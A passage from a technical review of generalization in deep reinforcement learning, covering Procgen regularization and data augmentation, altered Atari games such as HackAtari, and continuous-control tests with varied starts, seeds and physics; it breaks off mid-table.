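Cutout covers several rectangles of each image with random colours. This often hides the patch of scenery an agent would use to identify a level. Batch normalization rescales the output of each convolutional layer using the average and spread of the current batch of images. The rest of the batch keeps changing, so the same image produces slightly different outputs each time, and this noise makes exact memorization harder. Both methods clearly improved scores on held-out levels.

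Combining Cutout, batch normalization and the L2 penalty worked only slightly better than using one of them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the methods may address similar causes of overfitting.

All these runs used the same 500 levels. Repeating each method three to five times shows how much the results depend on chance in training, but not how much they depend on which 500 levels were used. Small differences between the methods may therefore not hold with a different set.

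### Adding randomness during training

Two ways of adding randomness helped more than any of these four methods. In one, each step had a fixed probability of using a random action instead of the agent's choice. In the other, Cobbe and colleagues raised PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for an unpredictable policy. The entropy of a policy in state s is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The standard agent already had a small bonus, with a weight of 0.01.

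Each change gave a similar improvement after 512 million steps. The agents with an L2 penalty trained for only half as long, so the comparison with them is not quite even. Neither form of randomness combined well with the other methods, and Cobbe and colleagues could not explain why.

By contrast, training with sticky actions or random starts helped only a little in the mazes of Zhang and colleagues. Their stronger negative result came from adding randomness during scoring, which the CoinRun experiment did not test, but that does not explain why the two studies got different results from adding it during training.

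The difference between the games probably matters more. No method could have helped with completely random rewards, and on the regular BASIC mazes, agents with 1,000 or more training levels had almost no room to improve.

The two kinds of randomness may also lead to different states. A random action in CoinRun can spoil a jump and leave the character off its usual route, while a sticky action in a maze is a much smaller disturbance. Weltevrede and colleagues' results with early exploration support this explanation. However, random starts in the mazes also varied the states, with little benefit. Varied states may help only when they break a misleading link, such as one between the background colour and the right action. Neither group tested the other's form of randomness, so the question is still open.

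### Altering the images on Procgen

Cutout is one kind of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) introduced RAD, which alters the images an agent learns from in many ways, including random cropping and colour changes.

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues showed in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that training on altered images can go wrong with PPO. PPO collects a batch of play and then updates the policy on it several times. For each action, it calculates the ratio π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s), which starts at 1 and measures how far the policy has moved. RAD uses the altered image f(s) in the numerator but the original image s in the denominator. Suppose the policy gives jumping a probability of 0.8 on the original screen and 0.2 on a grey version. The ratio is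 then 0.25 before the policy has changed, so the update treats the effect of the grey image as a change in the policy.

Their own method, DrAC (data-regularized actor-critic), leaves PPO's objective J_PPO unchanged and subtracts a penalty:

J = J_PPO − α · ( KL[π(·|s), π(·|f(s))] + (V(s) − V(f(s)))² )

The KL term measures how much the action probabilities differ between the two images, and the second term measures how much the value estimates V differ. In the experiments, α was 0.1. On Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, RAD with grey images or random filters did much worse than plain PPO, while DrAC with the same alterations matched or beat PPO.

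They tested eight alterations on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels, 25 million steps and ten runs per game. These are the average scores, with PPO's score on each game set to 100:

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| RAD, best alteration for each game | 109 | 131 |
| DrAC, best alteration for each game | 120 | 138 |
| DrAC, always cropping | 113 | 133 |
| DrAC, random choice at each update | 100 | 103 |
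| DrAC, automatic choice | 119 | 140 |

A few large gains raise these averages. When the alteration was chosen automatically, the score on new levels of BigFish rose from 4.0 to 9.7, but the median gain across the games was 18.5 per cent. The results for the "best" alterations are also slightly inflated, because Raileanu and colleagues picked those alterations using results on the test levels. The automatic version avoids this by favouring whichever alteration has recently led to the highest returns in training, so it needs no extra levels.

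Cropping was the best choice in nine games, but no alteration suits every game. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids cropping in games where the view is centred on the player, because cropping there can make the player hard to find, and avoids colour changes where colours carry meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that rotation is often destructive but works well in CaveFlyer. Such rules help, but the best alteration can differ even between games that look similar. Raileanu and colleagues give the example of Ninja and Jumper, where colour changes worked best on one and random filters on the other.

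### The 2020 Procgen competition

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a NeurIPS competition that compared complete training methods under one set of rules. In the final, the organizers ran each team's code on the 16 public games and on four that the teams had never seen, to guard against algorithms tuned too closely to the public ones. Agents trained for 8 million steps on 200 levels of each game and then played 1,000 random levels. A second track had the same number of steps but unlimited training levels. Scores run from about 0 to 1, and each is the best of three trials.

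| Entrant | 200 levels | Unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI (first with 200 levels) | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL (second) | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| ttom (fourth) | 0.494 | 0.639 |
| Joao Schapke (eighth) | 0.445 | 0.734 |
| Organizers' PPO baseline | 0.200 | 0.370 |

TRI used phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO that partly separates learning the policy from learning the value function. They found randomly shifting the image was the most consistent form of augmentation. MSRL kept ordinary PPO and got no benefit from augmentation, batch normalization or dropout. Their improvement came from an L2 penalty of 0.00001, a tenth of the best value on CoinRun, and from careful tuning of the network and other settings.

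These results don't isolate the effect of any one method, because the teams changed many things at once. Much of the improvement also seems to be faster learning in general. TRI beat the baseline by 0.41 with 200 levels and by 0.40 with unlimited levels, so the gap between the two settings hardly changed in absolute terms, though it fell from 46 to 21 per cent of the unlimited-level score. Schapke's entry came second with unlimited levels but eighth with 200, so fast learning on unlimited levels does not guarantee good generalization from a few.

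The entrant ttom gained most by doubling the network's width and averaging its final feature maps. Trumpp and colleagues proposed the same kind of averaging in Impoola more than four years later. They did so after a programming mistake had shrunk the layer that follows the feature maps and the agent still played well. That layer holds 84 per cent of the parameters in the standard IMPALA network. Averaging may also be a better first step than adding layers. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its baseline networks got worse as they became deeper, and that averaging reversed this.

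### Predicting generalization from the weights

Moulin and Elbers (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, tried to use only an agent's weights to estimate how well it would generalize. They trained many small PPO agents, measured each agent's mean return on unseen levels, and trained a separate network to predict that return. One version of the predictor processed the weights as an image, and the other used summary statistics for each layer, such as variance and percentiles.

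| Environment | Training levels per agent | Correlation, picture | Correlation, statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.941 | 0.885 |
| CoinRun | 20 | 0.423 | 0.568 |

A correlation of 0.568 accounts for about a third of the variation between CoinRun agents, but Moulin and Elbers judged it strong enough to use. They added the predicted return to PPO's training objective and kept the predictor frozen so that training could not inflate its predictions by changing it. They then trained 30 agents with each version of PPO for a million steps. In both environments, the modified version had a higher average return on unseen levels throughout training.

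The predictor estimates held-out return, which also depends on how much an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents used to build the predictor were each trained for only 150,000 steps, so its estimates may partly reflect which agents had learned to play at all. Training could also produce weights with a high predicted return but a low actual return on held-out levels.

A more basic problem when levels are scarce is that building the predictor requires many spare ones. Its training data came from 3,000 CoinRun agents that each played 500 unseen levels, and someone with that many spare levels could simply train on them. The method would be much more useful if a predictor built on one game worked on another, but Moulin and Elbers did not test this.

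### What to try first

Most of these methods have a setting to tune, so a researcher should first set aside some of the available levels for validation.

An IMPALA network with averaged feature maps is a good starting point, since averaging adds no parameters and needs no extra training. An L2 penalty also adds little computation, and sensible values to try are between 0.00001 and 0.0001. For games played from images, random cropping with DrAC's penalty is a good next step. It requires no extra game steps, but the network has to process the altered images as well as the originals. Random actions or a higher entropy bonus may help more than any of these, but the CoinRun experiments used twice as many training steps for them. A fair comparison requires giving the unmodified agent the same extra training.

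A smaller gap is not enough to show that a method worked, since it may come from worse play on the training levels, as it partly did for Nature-CNN. A researcher should therefore report both scores. Raileanu and colleagues' scores for PPO and for DrAC with automatic choice show why:

| Game | PPO, training / new | DrAC, training / new | Gap, PPO to DrAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.9 / 4.0 | 13.2 / 9.7 | 4.9 to 3.5 |
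| StarPilot | 29.8 / 24.7 | 35.3 / 30.2 | 5.1 to 5.1 |
| Plunder | 6.0 / 5.0 | 11.1 / 8.9 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| CaveFlyer | 6.8 / 5.1 | 5.7 / 5.3 | 1.7 to 0.4 |

The agents became much better at new levels of Plunder, which looks like a failure if judged by the gap alone. CaveFlyer looks like a success by that measure, but the agents mostly got worse at its training levels, and the rise of 0.2 on new ones is well within the variation between runs. Keshari similarly compared two networks on StarPilot after 25 million steps and found that their gaps differed significantly, but the whole difference came from the training levels.

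The gap can also appear to narrow because of how researchers record the training score. Random actions, masked images and dropout tend to lower an agent's score while they are active, so the gap will look too small if they are on for the training score and off for the test. To avoid this, the evaluator should switch them off, freeze the agent and replay the training levels before calculating the gap.

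## Testing a trained agent on altered Atari games

When an agent is trained on one Atari game from its usual start, there are often no held-out levels on which to measure a generalization gap. An evaluator can still freeze the agent, alter the game, and measure how far the score falls. A lower score is hard to interpret because the altered game is out-of-distribution and may also be harder or offer fewer points.

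### Rebuilding Breakout and Amidar

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) used a version of the game whose layout they could change. They trained A3C on the standard layout for 200,000 frames, then tested it on four variants without further training. One raises the paddle by a few pixels. Another puts a wall in the middle of the screen, which the player must aim around. In the "moving target" variant, a group of bricks reappears somewhere else each time the ball hits it. The last variant has no bricks, and the player must keep three balls in the air.

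They compared A3C with their own method, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between nearby objects and uses them to plan. The Schema Network receives a list of objects instead of an image, so they also trained a version of A3C that received the same information in extra image channels.

| Variant | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
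| Raised paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Middle wall | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on the standard layout, but Kansky and colleagues don't report A3C's score there. We therefore can't tell how well A3C had learned the standard game, after very little training by Atari standards, or how much its score dropped on the variants. Most of the variants also require a new strategy. An agent that plays the standard layout perfectly has never had to aim around a wall, so its failure to do so isn't evidence of memorization. The raised paddle is a better test because the old strategy should still work.

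Another of their experiments is more informative, because the agent could have learned the rule from its training. Bricks of six colours earned a point, bricks of two other colours lost a point, and the bad bricks appeared in random places, so colour predicted reward but position did not. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network averaged 5.8. A3C averaged −3.8 with the image alone and 1.6 with the object information, and it showed no preference for the good side. A3C may still have learned the rule and been unable to aim, though, and the scores varied a lot between episodes.

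Witty and colleagues rebuilt Amidar as a simulator in which an experimenter can add or remove objects, or change a property such as an enemy's position. Filling in a single line segment cut a DQN agent's reward by an order of magnitude. Unlike an adversarial attack, their method did not search for the most damaging changes. They also trained comparison agents on each altered condition, because a low score might only mean that the new starting state was difficult.

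The paper treats changes to the rules of the game, such as a new pattern of enemy movement, as a separate problem called transfer learning. Everything the agent has learned about how Amidar works is still true when one segment is filled in. New enemy behaviour makes some of it false, and the agent cannot correct this because its weights are frozen.

### Using the modes in the original games

Many Atari games came with alternative modes and difficulty settings. Each combination of mode and difficulty is called a flavour, and the ALE supports 414 flavours of 48 games. The games' designers made these flavours to entertain people, long before anyone used the games to test AI, so the flavours themselves don't reflect researchers' bias. The console's small memory also kept the flavours of each game fairly similar.

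In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used 13 flavours of four games. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default flavour of each game, with sticky actions, and tested the frozen agents on the other nine flavours. Each score is an average over five training runs, with 100 episodes per run.

In Freeway, a chicken crosses a multi-lane road and earns a point for each crossing. DQN scored 31.4 on the default road. It scored 15.8 in a version where cars change speed, compared with 29.9 for an agent trained on that version. On a busier road with buses and faster traffic, it scored 0.2. The table also gives the score from repeating the best single action throughout the game.

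| Flavour | Trained on default | Trained on this flavour | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, changing speeds | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, busier road | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, busier road, harsher collisions | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Hero, starting at a later level | 34 | 326 | 12 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
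| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 754 | 193 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields, wider ship | 140 | 699 | 181 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 518 | 175 |

(It is not certain what else changed in the flavour with changing speeds. Farebrother and colleagues describe it in one place as the default road with varying speeds, and in another as the busier road with varying speeds.)

Much of the fall from 31.4 to 0.2 occurred because the busier road is harder. Always going up, the best single action in Freeway, earned 23.0 on the default road but only 5.0 on the busier one. DQN also struggled to learn the busier road when it trained there, and with harsher collisions it learned nothing in 50 million frames. The strongest evidence of poor generalization is therefore that a DQN agent that had nearly mastered the default road did worse on the busier road than a policy that ignores the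 traffic.

The default agent did much better in Breakout. With the bricks hidden, it scored almost two thirds as much as an agent trained on that flavour, and far more than it could have by repeating any single action.

In Hero, the player works through a series of mazes to rescue trapped miners. The default agent usually reached level 3 and sometimes level 4, and the altered flavour starts at level 5. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the agent may have memorized routes, since level 5 adds few new mechanics. But the agent had never reached the level 5 maze, so a very low score is unsurprising, and this is closer to a test on a held-out level than to a change in the game.

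The researchers also saved a copy of each agent every 500,000 frames and tested it on the other flavours. As the agent trained on the default Freeway road, its score on the busier roads rose and then fell. When the cars changed speed, the score levelled off instead. No other game showed such a clear rise and fall. The difficulty of the busier road can't explain the fall, because an earlier copy of the same agent had done better there. However, the early peak may not represent much skill. An agent that had learned little more than to go up would do fairly well on the busier road, and it could lose that advantage as it learned to time its moves to the default traffic.

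### Regularization and further practice

Farebrother and colleagues then trained DQN with dropout and an L2 penalty, two methods that had also helped on CoinRun. Scores rose on seven of the nine altered flavours, though often by less than the variation between runs. The agents did worse on the default flavours they had trained on, with scores falling from 31.4 to 25.9 on Freeway and from 72.5 to 34.1 on Breakout.

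The largest relative gains were on the busier Freeway roads, where scores rose from 0.2 to 5.8 and from 0.1 to 4.4. But an agent that always moves up scores 5.0 and 4.2 on those roads. Farebrother and colleagues noticed that scores flattened out under strong dropout, and suggested that the network might be favouring one action whatever was on the screen. A weaker form of this tendency could explain the gains, which an evaluator could check by recording how often the agent chooses each action. The settings for dropout and the penalty also came from a search on Freeway that took the altered flavours into account, so those flavours were not held out from tuning.

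Further training helped much more. The agents started with the weights they had learned on the default flavour and trained on the new one for another 50 million frames. On the busier Freeway road, the regularized agent scored 25.4 and the unregularized one 22.5. An agent trained only on that road for the same total of 100 million frames scored 7.5. The regularized agents beat those trained from scratch for 100 million frames on six of the nine flavours.

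DQN had therefore learned something reusable, even where the frozen policy was useless, but what it had learned seems to depend on the game. In another version of the experiment, the regularized agents kept only their convolutional layers, which process the image, and relearned the rest. On Space Invaders with moving shields, these agents scored 998, almost as much as the 1,034 of agents that kept the whole network, so the image processing had probably carried over. On the busier Freeway road, they scored 0.7. Agents that kept the whole network probably did better there because of a tendency to move up, which would let them find the first rewards sooner.

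### Editing the console's memory

Many of these flavours make the game harder, and an agent might fail for that reason alone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tried to rule this out with changes that mostly make games easier or only alter their appearance. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the emulated console's memory during play because the games' source code is not public. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

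Their main example is Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball, so an agent can judge where the ball is by watching the opponent. HackAtari breaks this link in three steps:

1. It reads the memory value for the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive while the ball is moving towards the agent.
2. While the value is positive, it overwrites the opponent's vertical position with the previous one, so the opponent stands still.
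3. When the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally again.

The change should barely affect an agent that follows the ball, but DQN's Pong score fell from 19 to −15, where −21 is the worst possible. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent's choice, would not have exposed the problem. Blüml and colleagues report that these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be watching everything it should.

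They tested six kinds of agent: DQN, three of its successors (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA here is an actor-critic training method, and the network of that name in earlier sections was designed for it. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games. The tests covered 17 games with one to four variations each, and people also played one variation of 15 of them. These are some of the scores on the original game and then on the altered one:

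| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops | 19, −15 | 18, −15 | 9, 6 | −15, −12 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27, 0 | 31, 8 | 33, 35 | 18, 36 |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 9,669, 19 | 13,525, 0 | 6,244, 0 | 460, 2,431 |
| Boxing, player turned red | 92, −2 | 99, −1 | 94, −3 | −3, −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 123, 4 | 391, 4 | 303, 76 | 8, 10 |
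| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232, 602 | 7,225, 357 | 3,652, 631 | 997, 674 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173, 475 | 1,406, 1,158 | 11,514, 8,252 | 238, 287 |

IMPALA held up best, and its average over all the variations stayed above the level of expert human players. It still lost more than half its score, measured relative to random play, on 10 of the 15 variations that people played. Bowling counts as a loss by this measure even though IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, because the score for random play rose from 63 to 90.

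A single altered game is a poor basis for ranking algorithms. In another HackAtari version of Freeway with stopped cars, apparently at the edge of the road, IMPALA's score fell from 33 to 11 and PPO's rose from 31 to 39, the reverse of their results in the table. Blüml and colleagues think IMPALA's training method may explain why it was the most robust overall, but IMPALA also used a more complex network than DQN.

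Colour changes barely affected agents that receive information about objects instead of the raw screen. In Boxing, an agent that saw only masks marking the objects' positions scored 96 whether or not the player was red. Most gameplay changes still hurt the object-based agents, though less than they hurt agents that learned from pixels. The most robust agent, SCoBots, uses decision trees and lost less than 30 per cent of its performance on 9 of the 15 games.

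### The comparison with people

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and gave each person one game. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 to get a score, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained in the analysis, but the main text gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants. Scores rose on the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars, and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man.

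The design favoured the human players in several ways. They could learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' parameters were frozen. They always played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of their improvement, and there was no comparison group that played only the original game. They also received written instructions explaining the aim of the game, and the example page for Freeway includes the statement that all the cars are stopped. The study later asked participants to identify the change, so it is unclear how many knew about it beforehand.

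The same 15 minutes of practice, or 54,000 frames at the console's normal speed, would probably not have helped the agents much. When Farebrother and colleagues let their unregularized DQN agents practise the Freeway flavour with changing speeds for 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play, the score rose only from 15.8 to 20.8. A fairer test might therefore have produced almost the same result, but it would have shown that people learn much faster than the agents, rather than that agents memorize.

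Relative changes also don't show how well the people and agents played. People scored −15 on ordinary Pong, so they had little room to get worse. After the change they scored −12, only a little better than the DQN agents, which had fallen from 19. On the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, MDQN lost almost two thirds of its original score but still scored 1,412, about twice as much as the people.

### What a failure on an altered game shows

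In ordinary Pong, following the ball and following the opponent's paddle can work about equally well. Let c₀ be the training game, and let π_ball and π_paddle be policies that use the two strategies. If

G(π_ball, c₀) = G(π_paddle, c₀),

then the training reward gives no reason to prefer one to the other, however long the agent trains. They differ only in an altered game c₁, which never appears in training. Which one the agent learns depends on its inductive bias. A person comes to Pong already knowing that a ball keeps moving whatever the opponent does, and that a paddle's colour rarely matters. The agent's failure may therefore show that it lacked this knowledge, not that it memorized its training game.

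The Pong shortcut is a general rule, but it holds for a narrower range of games than the evaluator had in mind. Watching the opponent works in any rally of ordinary Pong, including rallies the agent has never seen, so the shortcut isn't memorization in the sense of a response tied to a particular level.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs towards her baby and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue, and regard this as a misunderstanding of the goal. But the agents' only goal in training was the score, while the human players had read what the game was about. Removing the monkeys takes away a source of points that the agents had learned to exploit.

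Blüml and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a drop in performance on a harder game, like many of the Atari flavours, could mean only that the agent adapts badly to added difficulty. But they argue that a drop on an easier game must come from a flaw in what the agent learned. This improves on the earlier tests and rules out difficulty as the explanation for games such as Pong. However, an easier game can still be unfamiliar. They define a simplification as a change that doesn't make people do worse, and people bring a great deal of knowledge to the task.

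The two sides are closer than they seem, since Blüml and colleagues also conclude that agents need more human-like inductive biases. Their object-based agents coped well with new colours, which supports the idea that knowledge was missing. Giving an agent objects instead of pixels builds in the knowledge that colour doesn't matter.

Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, though. The study tested five of the six kinds of agent on Space Invaders (all but C51), all trained on the same version, in which the shields always start in the same place. Moving the shields by three pixels reduced DQN's score by 89 per cent but PPO's by only 18 per cent. Even a one-pixel shift, which people often don't notice, reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314. The old strategy should still work after such a small change, so DQN probably depended on exact positions on the screen. PPO's result shows that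 training on one version of the game does not make this dependence inevitable.

The failure matters more than its cause to someone who wants to use an agent where colours or opponents may change. A claim that the agent memorized its training game needs more evidence than the failure alone.

### Getting better evidence

The most direct approach is to vary the feature during training and then test the agent on a new variation. An evaluator could train an agent on Pong against opponents that move in several different ways, then test it against one that stands still. If the agent still relied on the opponent's paddle, a lack of evidence during training could no longer explain it. Kansky and colleagues' experiment with brick colours is the closest to this.

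Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly extended the tests. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on HackAtari, rewrote more than 45 Atari games in *JAXtari* so that researchers can change the rules directly in the code. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on altered versions. Scores usually fell and rarely improved. This extends the earlier finding to a wider range of changes, but the agents again trained only on the unaltered games, so the results don't settle what the failures mean.

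The new software also allows changes that no frozen agent could handle, such as turning a bonus into a penalty. An average that included these changes would be even harder to interpret than the Pong result. The software's speed may be more useful, because a PPO agent can learn from the screen for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. This makes it much faster to train agents on some variations and hold out others for testing.

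Other researchers use altered games to compare methods. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* trains agents on 13 Atari games and tests them on HackAtari's variations, and *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests two agents on all 25 combinations of five paddle colours and five brick colours in Breakout. Knowing whether one method loses less performance than another on the same changes is useful whichever explanation is right.

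*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests ten agents per algorithm on recoloured Breakout after every million training steps. It recolours the bricks and, as a control, the score display and the wall above them, changing a similar number of pixels. This control can help distinguish a dependence on the bricks' colour from a reaction to any change of that size.

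## Testing control policies with changed starting states and dynamics

In a physics simulator, an evaluator can raise gravity by 10 per cent and leave everything else unchanged. Few changes to an Atari game are as precise, so simulated control is a good setting for measuring how much change a trained policy can tolerate.

In these tasks, the agent moves a simulated body. It usually receives the positions and speeds of the joints instead of an image, and its actions are torques, the turning forces that motors apply at the joints. Researchers call this continuous control because a torque can take any value within a range. In Reacher, a two-link arm has to touch a target. In Thrower, an arm throws a ball into a box, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot hops forward. Two older tasks have continuous states but only two or three possible actions. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right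 to keep a pole balanced on it, and in Acrobot, it swings up a two-link pendulum.

### Why a policy may learn only one trajectory

The standard walking tasks start the robot upright, in nearly the same pose every time, and end the episode if it falls. A policy that soon settles into a regular stride keeps visiting the same small set of states. Its behaviour in other states hardly affects its return, so training does little to improve that behaviour.

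In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) describe the resulting policies as trajectory-centric. Their two-legged walker walked very well from its usual start, but a small push made it fall, and it could not get up. Their swimmer could not turn back after they changed its heading.

A narrow range of states can also make a task easier. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compared versions of Swimmer with and without resets to the starting position. Agents did better with resets, largely because the resets kept them in a small region near the start. A high score on such a task may therefore partly reflect how few states the agent encounters.

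Rajeswaran and colleagues found the same brittleness in much simpler policies, so large neural networks are not its cause. The average action of their linear policy is Ws + b, where s is the observations, W is a matrix and b is a constant. Hopper has 11 observations and three motors, so W has only 33 entries. Their radial-basis (RBF) policy passes random mixtures of the observations through a sine function, then applies the same kind of linear formula to the results. The table compares published scores for neural networks with the scores of these policies when they take their average action.

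| Task | Linear | RBF | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The RBF policy beat the networks on five of the six tasks, but on only three when it sampled its actions randomly around the average. A policy with 33 weights is too small to memorize a long list of moves, but it can still fail completely outside its training states.

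### Wider starts and pushes

Rajeswaran and colleagues then redesigned the training by starting some of the walker's episodes with the robot lying on the ground and randomizing the headings of the swimmer and the ant. They also stopped ending episodes early, adjusted the rewards to encourage recovery, and made some robots heavier or weaker. The hopper and the walker learned to get up and carry on. The linear policy also learned to do this, but its gait was less efficient than that of the RBF policy or a neural network.

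To test the trained policies, they pushed the walker and the hopper for half a second along the direction of travel, turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees either way, and measured how far each robot got. For the walker and the hopper, they compared standard training, training that didn't end episodes early but kept the usual narrow range of starting states, and training with varied starting states. Agents trained from varied starting states did best. None of them had been pushed during training, so any ability to recover came from the states they had visited.

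The standard walker's failure to get up is weak evidence of memorization, because its training ended whenever it fell and it had no chance to learn. Its failure to absorb a small push while upright is more informative, though it may still have passed through few such states. (How much of the state space an agent visits is a possible cause of failure in its own right.)

### Counting the starting states

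Zhang, Ballas and Pineau used the generalization gap to measure the effect of starting states. In their 2018 experiments, a seed fixes the starting state and, in some tasks, the position of the goal, so each seed is a level. They trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. They used a variant of DQN for Cartpole and Acrobot, and PPO for the arms, and ran each experiment five times.

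| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Cartpole, four numbers as input | No overfitting |
| Cartpole, from pixels | Clear overfitting |
| Acrobot, six numbers or pixels | Overfitting with few seeds, little from about 10 |
| Reacher | Good generalization |
| Thrower | Overfitting with few seeds, little from 5 |
| ThrowerMulti | Overfitting even with 100 seeds |

ThrowerMulti has five boxes in random places, and the observation includes a number that identifies the right one. This small addition raised the number of seeds needed from 5 to more than 100. When the agent trained on one seed, its score on the test seeds rose slightly and then fell as training went on.

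These numbers are far smaller than the thousands of levels that agents needed on CoinRun. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks have little noise and few misleading patterns. To test this, they built a task from photographs and handwritten digits. The agent starts at the centre of a hidden image, uncovers a small window with each move, and guesses what the image shows. With digits, a gap remained after training on 10,000 images.

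The result for Cartpole from pixels should be read with some caution. In a separate test, agents trained from pixels scored about 20 whether they had trained on 1 seed or 100, while agents given the four numbers scored between 90 and 146. The pixel agents may have had trouble learning any general way to balance the pole, in which case more seeds would not have been enough. Averages over five runs can also be erratic. In a similar test on Reacher, agents trained on two seeds scored −27.2, far worse than the −11.3 of agents trained on one.

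The gap was larger when the networks also predicted the next state and reward. Reacher, which had shown no overfitting, now had a gap, and Thrower's gap grew. Zhang and colleagues think learning the dynamics from a few seeds compounds the bias in the data. They added the predictions to DQN and PPO as extra outputs, so the result may not apply to agents that use a learned model to plan.

### Random rewards by region

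The maze study randomized the reward of each object. Control tasks rarely have separate objects to collect, so Zhang and colleagues randomized rewards by region. They divided one part of the state, such as the angle of the pole in Cartpole, into three equal ranges. With probability p, they multiplied all rewards in a range by a random number between −1 and 1. Each seed had its own fixed set of multipliers.

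Agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards, even when p was 1. Agents trained on 100 seeds could not learn the random rewards, but they learned the true reward as long as some of it remained, and their performance collapsed only at p = 1. Results on Thrower were similar.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure with 100 seeds to limited capacity, but the networks may also have lacked the information they needed. A maze's layout identifies the level at every step. In Cartpole, two episodes with different multipliers can pass through almost the same position, speed and angle, so the observation may not reveal which multiplier applies. The maze networks' success with 1,000 random levels and the Cartpole network's failure with 100 seeds therefore do not show that the maze networks can memorize more.

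Cartpole is also a poor task for this test. Its normal reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, so any positive multiplier still rewards balancing. An agent that learns to collect random rewards can therefore play the original game well.

### What more seeds cure

Zhang and colleagues also tested the Thrower agents under conditions that training had not included. In one test they multiplied the starting state by up to 100, and in the other they added random noise to every observation. Returns in Thrower are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

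| Training seeds | Normal test | Start × 20 | Start × 100 | Noise, variance 0.1 | Noise, variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −101.1 | −110.3 | −106.0 | −114.8 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −78.4 | −84.8 | −84.8 | −100.0 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.9 | −64.5 | −69.0 | −106.3 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −56.7 | −70.7 | −72.6 | −103.0 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −50.3 | −58.9 | −64.2 | −93.7 |

Increasing the number of training seeds from 1 to 5 raised the normal test return by 48 points, and increasing it from 5 to 100 added only 3 more. The agents trained on many seeds also handled a much wider range of starting states. Multiplying the starting state by 20 lowered the 100-seed agents' return by less than a point, and multiplying it by 100 lowered their return by about 9 points.

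Sensor noise was much more damaging. At a variance of 0.2, the 5-seed agents scored −106.3, worse than the 1-seed agents did without noise. Even the 100-seed agents lost most of their advantage, scoring −93.7. Extra seeds give the agent more starts and goals to practise on, but the sensors are perfect in every seed, so the agent gets no practice with noisy readings.

The fall in performance also doesn't measure memorization, because noise hides information and even the best possible policy would probably do worse. Training another agent with the noise switched on would show how much of the fall is avoidable.

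### Changing the body and the forces

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested changes to the physics itself. They used six tasks, each in three versions. The fixed version keeps the usual physical parameters. The random version draws each parameter from a range around its usual value at the start of every episode, and the extreme version draws from two bands just outside that range. These are the values for Hopper:

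| Parameter | Fixed | Random | Extreme |
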